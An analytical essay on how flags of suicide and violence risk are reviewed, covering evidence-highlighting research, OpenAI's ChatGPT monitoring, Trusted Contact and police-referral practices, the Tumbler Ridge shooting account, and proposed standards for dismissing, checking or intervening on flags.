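The Vanderbilt model uses coded records, while other systems analyze what people write and can show a reviewer the sentences that suggest a risk. Researchers compared methods for finding these sentences through the CLPsych 2024 shared task, a competition in which teams worked on the same data.

*Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), by one of the teams, describes a task in which the organisers supplied posts from a Reddit forum about suicide and a low, moderate or high risk level for each user. The teams' software had to highlight passages that supported the level and summarise the evidence. The organisers automatically compared the results with experts' highlights and summaries. In this team's system, a language model received the posts and the risk level and returned the passages or summary. *Integrating Supervised Extractive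 and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization* (2024) combined a model trained to pick out passages with one that generates text.

This helps reviewers find relevant sentences in a long series of posts, but it doesn't test whether the risk level is right, because the software is given the level and has to find support for it. A reviewer who wants to contest the level needs passages that count against it. The highlights also can't faithfully explain the level, because people assigned it before the software read anything.

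Newer research aims to detect risk and ground the result in evidence. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) does this for suicide-risk detection, and *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026) also verifies psychosocial factors, such as isolation or a recent bereavement. Grounding makes a flag easier to check because the reviewer can look up the passage it cites, though a genuine passage can still mislead when it appears alone.

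Suppose a woman writes this post:

"Last winter my brother told me there was no point in making plans. I didn't know what to say. He's doing much better now, and I'd like to hear how other families talk about this."

Suppose a woman writes in a post that months ago her brother said "there was no point in making plans", but that he has since improved. Software might highlight the quoted words and show only those to a reviewer, who would probably think she was describing her own feelings now. Checking that the words appear in the post would not reveal the mistake, because the highlight is an exact quotation.

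The reviewer needs to read the whole post, as a moderator does when checking a quoted threat. The software should also highlight "He's doing much better now". The whole post shows that the flagged sentence is not evidence of danger to the woman, but it doesn't show that she is safe.

Context can also make a harmless sentence worrying. Someone may give away a pet and thank old friends without ever mentioning suicide, so no single sentence stands out. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) lists misinterpretation among the risks of using language models to detect suicidal thoughts and calls for people to stay involved.

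### Who sees a flagged ChatGPT conversation

People also write about suicide and violence to chatbots. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Classifiers, language models and other software flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

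The company treats suicide differently. In 2025 it said that it directed suicidal users to professional help instead of contacting the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains:

1. The user names an adult, who has to accept.
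2. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation herself.
3. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of doing so in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It includes no chat details or transcripts.

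This procedure respects the flagged person more than most procedures do. She chooses the contact in advance, learns about the flag before anyone else outside OpenAI, and can explain a misunderstanding to the contact. But an hour can be too long in an emergency, and OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not a crisis response system.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts, but these may be unreliable. In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that alerts about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

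OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but its description of its process doesn't mention telling users that it has referred them to the police or letting them challenge the referral. There is good reason not to warn someone who may be about to attack, but without a warning, a novelist plotting a thriller can't show the manuscript to explain the flagged messages until the police are already involved.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The total doesn't show how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. To be useful, the report would need to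 include how many flags reviewers dismissed and what the police found.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The 18-year-old suspect also died. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities".

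O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. Software detected the account, and human reviewers banned it but did not refer it to the police because they had not found "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

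The shooting shows that the person was dangerous, but whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision eight months earlier depends on what the conversations contained. OpenAI had not released the conversations when BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* covered the letter. No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack either, since the police already knew the suspect from earlier mental health calls.

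Still, the case shows a weakness in requiring a danger to be imminent. A person can be months from acting and already need attention. A ban doesn't provide that, because nobody talks to the person, and the company can no longer monitor them unless it detects a new account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, improve how it detects banned users who return, and periodically check its detection thresholds. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, according to BetaKit.

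The letter says some of the work on the criteria was done "several months" earlier, but doesn't say when they took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, reviewing old cases under them might have led to a referral. Any operator that loosens its criteria should review the serious cases it dismissed under the old ones.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also be able to end chats automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to CNA. These measures may interrupt someone planning an attack, but they could also cut off a survivor who keeps talking about the violence she experienced.

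Lawsuits over the shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The allegation is unproven, but the company could guard against such interference by keeping staff responsible for its public image out of decisions about alerting the police.

### Dismissing, checking or intervening

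A reviewer who doubts a flag can dismiss it, have a trained person make a minimally intrusive check, or start an emergency intervention. The more an action could harm the flagged person if the flag is wrong, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Dismissing a flag also needs a reason, because someone could die if the flag is right.

| Response | Reasons it requires | When to tell the person | Who should review it |
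|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A specific mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis or words that someone else said | When staff correct the mistake, or when the person asks | A trained person who did not make the first decision |
| Low-intrusion check | A flag that nobody has good grounds to dismiss | At the start of the conversation | A supervisor, for a sample of cases |
| Emergency intervention | Recent evidence of serious danger to or from this person, and no milder step that would work in time | Beforehand if the danger is suicide and telling them is safe, otherwise as soon as it is safe | A senior clinician or investigator, beforehand if time allows |

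Not seeing a plan is a poor reason to dismiss a flag, because people don't always describe their plans. But a score is an equally poor reason for an emergency intervention. Even if the Vanderbilt model were perfectly calibrated, 49 out of 50 ambulances sent to people with a 2% risk would be unnecessary.

Checking is a suitable response to most disputed flags. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* describes how nurses at Vanderbilt screen patients with a short version of the Columbia scale, a standard questionnaire. They ask every patient they screen about a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts and suicidal behaviour. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, they also ask about method, intention and plans.

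A patient's answers about suicidal thoughts can change the estimated risk a lot, but a denial doesn't prove that the patient is safe. Suppose software flags 1,000 patients, of whom 20 would attempt suicide if they got no help. Ten of those 20 admit to suicidal thoughts, as do 50 of the other 980. The risk is about 17% among patients who say yes and about 1% among those who say no. A nurse should take a denial seriously but still consider what else she knows, such as a relative's worries.

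*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* covers three large US health systems, where a worrying answer to a routine question should lead to a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, staff refer the patient to outpatient support or emergency care, depending on urgency. The process may stop if the patient denies any risk or refuses to answer, but a clinician can continue if there is reason to.

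As with a ward alert, the nurse can mention the flag: "The computer suggested I ask how you've been feeling. It can be wrong."

Chatbot companies have no nurse present who can follow up a flag by talking to the user. Reading more of the conversation can help check the flag, but it intrudes on the user's privacy and gives no chance to ask the user questions. A trusted contact can talk to the user but may have no training. Companies could offer a conversation with a trained crisis counsellor, especially when a case is worrying but doesn't meet the standard for calling the police.

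Appeals won't reveal most flags that were wrongly dismissed. A user who is banned or visited by the police has a reason to complain, but someone planning an attack won't object when a reviewer decides to do nothing, and the intended victims don't know there was a decision. The operator has to arrange a review of these decisions without waiting for a complaint. In a serious case, a second trained person should read the original conversation or record before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, and should be able to order a check or an emergency response without a manager's approval. If both decide not to act, they should record why and set a date to review the case again, because someone who poses no immediate danger may become dangerous months later.
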